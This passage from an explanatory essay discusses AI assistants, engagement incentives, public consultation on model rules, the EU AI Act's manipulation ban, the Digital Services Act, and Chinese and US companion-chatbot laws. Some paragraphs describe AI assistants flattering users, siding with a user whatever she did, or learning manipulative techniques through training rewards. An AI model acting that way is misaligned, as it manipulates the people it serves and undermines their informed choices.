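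OpenAI can reply that adverts fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig took that problem seriously and suggested other remedies, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users, or giving an independent body binding power over how the company uses conversations.

Advertising can shape what users want from ChatGPT even if adverts are kept separate from answers and no advertiser influences them. Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two equally accurate versions of a model. Conversations with the first last four exchanges on average, and conversations with the second last six, because it ends each answer with an appealing question. If OpenAI shows one advert for every two exchanges, the second version earns 50% more. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for revenue rules out choosing it for that reason, so the promise matters at least as much as the label on the advert,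 though it is harder for users to check.

Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude would stay ad-free. That removes one motive for keeping people talking, but a company that sells subscriptions still gains when its customers want to come back.

### Asking the public

Both companies have invited members of the public to help write their rules. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version, OpenAI said it planned to consult "globally representative stakeholders", meaning policymakers, trusted institutions and experts as well as the public.

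In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. Only about half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and the model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version.

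The effect on the product was much smaller. Anthropic was free to decide how much of the result to use, and when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. The participants had voted without debating, because the software did not let them reply to one another, so the process was closer to an opinion poll than to one of Fishkin's deliberative polls.

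OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. Participants largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. A small sample can represent a large population well, so having roughly one participant for every 1.2 million current weekly ChatGPT users is a less serious weakness than OpenAI's control of the process. The company chose what to ask and which disagreements to act on, and participants had only an advisory role.

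Agreement with the Spec is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT had been available for almost three years and some participants had probably learned from it how an assistant is supposed to behave. Sunstein made the same point about viewers who seemed satisfied with the television schedule they had grown up with.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Unlike the companies' rules, the ban has public authority, because an elected parliament and the governments of the member states passed the Act. National authorities enforce it and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025, but they do not bind the courts.

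The ban's first condition is that an AI system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Giving someone honest reasons does not meet this condition. The Commission also treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they rely on transparent methods and on the user's own preferences and controls. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission's guidelines also cover some unintended manipulation. A system may fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques because people rewarded them during training, even though the developer did not want this, so a flattering assistant could in principle qualify.

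The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". This tests behaviour and understanding, and what someone wants can change without affecting either. For example, a viewer who has come to prefer comedies still knows what she is choosing when she puts one on.

The technique must also cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That is hard to prove for any one person when the technique only slightly changes how likely each person is to choose something, though a regulator might be able to show an effect on a whole electorate.

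Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group. The Commission says a music service that detects its listeners' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones, is unlikely to cause significant harm. It says the same of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the discomfort of quitting does not count as significant harm.

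In the smoking example, the Act differs from most standards that philosophers have proposed. If the smoker never agreed to subliminal methods, the chatbot has bypassed his judgment without permission, and many people would say it had no right to. The Commission permits this because he is likely to benefit. The ban therefore covers illegitimate methods only when their use is harmful. An introductory passage of the Act adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

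The woman who quarrelled with her sister might have a stronger case than the viewer. An assistant that sides with her whatever she has done could count as deceptive, and she might have apologised without it. But a regulator would have to show that the lack of an apology caused significant harm. A permanent break between the sisters might qualify, though a few weeks of coldness probably would not.

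A companion provision, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits such a vulnerability, even without a manipulative technique, but the tests of distortion and significant harm must still be met.

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The EU regulates feeds mainly through its Digital Services Act of 2022. Online platforms that recommend content must explain in their terms the main factors behind the ranking. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict what they will like. Every year, these large platforms must assess whether their design creates risks to public debate, elections or people's mental well-being, and reduce any they find. They must let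 approved researchers use their data to study those risks. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

This provides much of the openness that Benn and Lazar found missing, without putting the state in charge of the ranking. It protects tastes less well, because the feed without profiling need not be the default, and people have to know about it and want it. Switching to it may also come too late for people who already follow accounts that the ranking introduced, as may have happened in the trial on X.

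A platform can also make the alternative tiresome to use. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to respect their choice.

The European Commission came closest to regulating what users want in February 2026, when it announced preliminary findings against TikTok. It objected to endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed whether these encouraged compulsive use, especially among children. It thought TikTok might have to change the basic design of the service, for example by introducing effective breaks. TikTok rejected the findings. The complaint was about how strongly people want to keep watching, so it would not apply to a feed that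 shifted users' tastes from documentaries to comedy while they watched only half an hour a day.

The Act's rules for platforms apply to services that spread users' posts to the public, so it is not clear that they cover private conversations with a chatbot.

### Companion chatbots in China and the United States

China's rules specifically for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional ties with users took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace people's social lives, control their minds or make them addicted. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to give them an easy way to leave.

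These draft provisions addressed users' desire for an AI's companionship more directly than the European ban does. But they would also have required providers to train their systems on data that reflected core socialist values. The government would thus have limited companies' power to shape people while using that power for its own ends. Pangle asked which virtues a state may cultivate, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who decide this.

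American states have focused on disclosure and suicide risk. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties but requires the three-hour reminders only for users the company knows are children. People injured by a violation can sue. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

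An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing, but legislators removed that provision. The remaining reminders correct the belief that a companion is human, but a user can know it is software, as the participants in Kirk's trials did, and still want its company.

States would have to contend with the First Amendment if they wanted to regulate adults' feeds further. The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine because broadcast frequencies were scarce, but feeds have no such scarcity. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority reasoned that a platform that selects and arranges posts by its own standards expresses itself much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just to improve the balance of views. The justices left open whether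 this protection covers a feed that responds only to how its users behave, as the viewer's home screen does.
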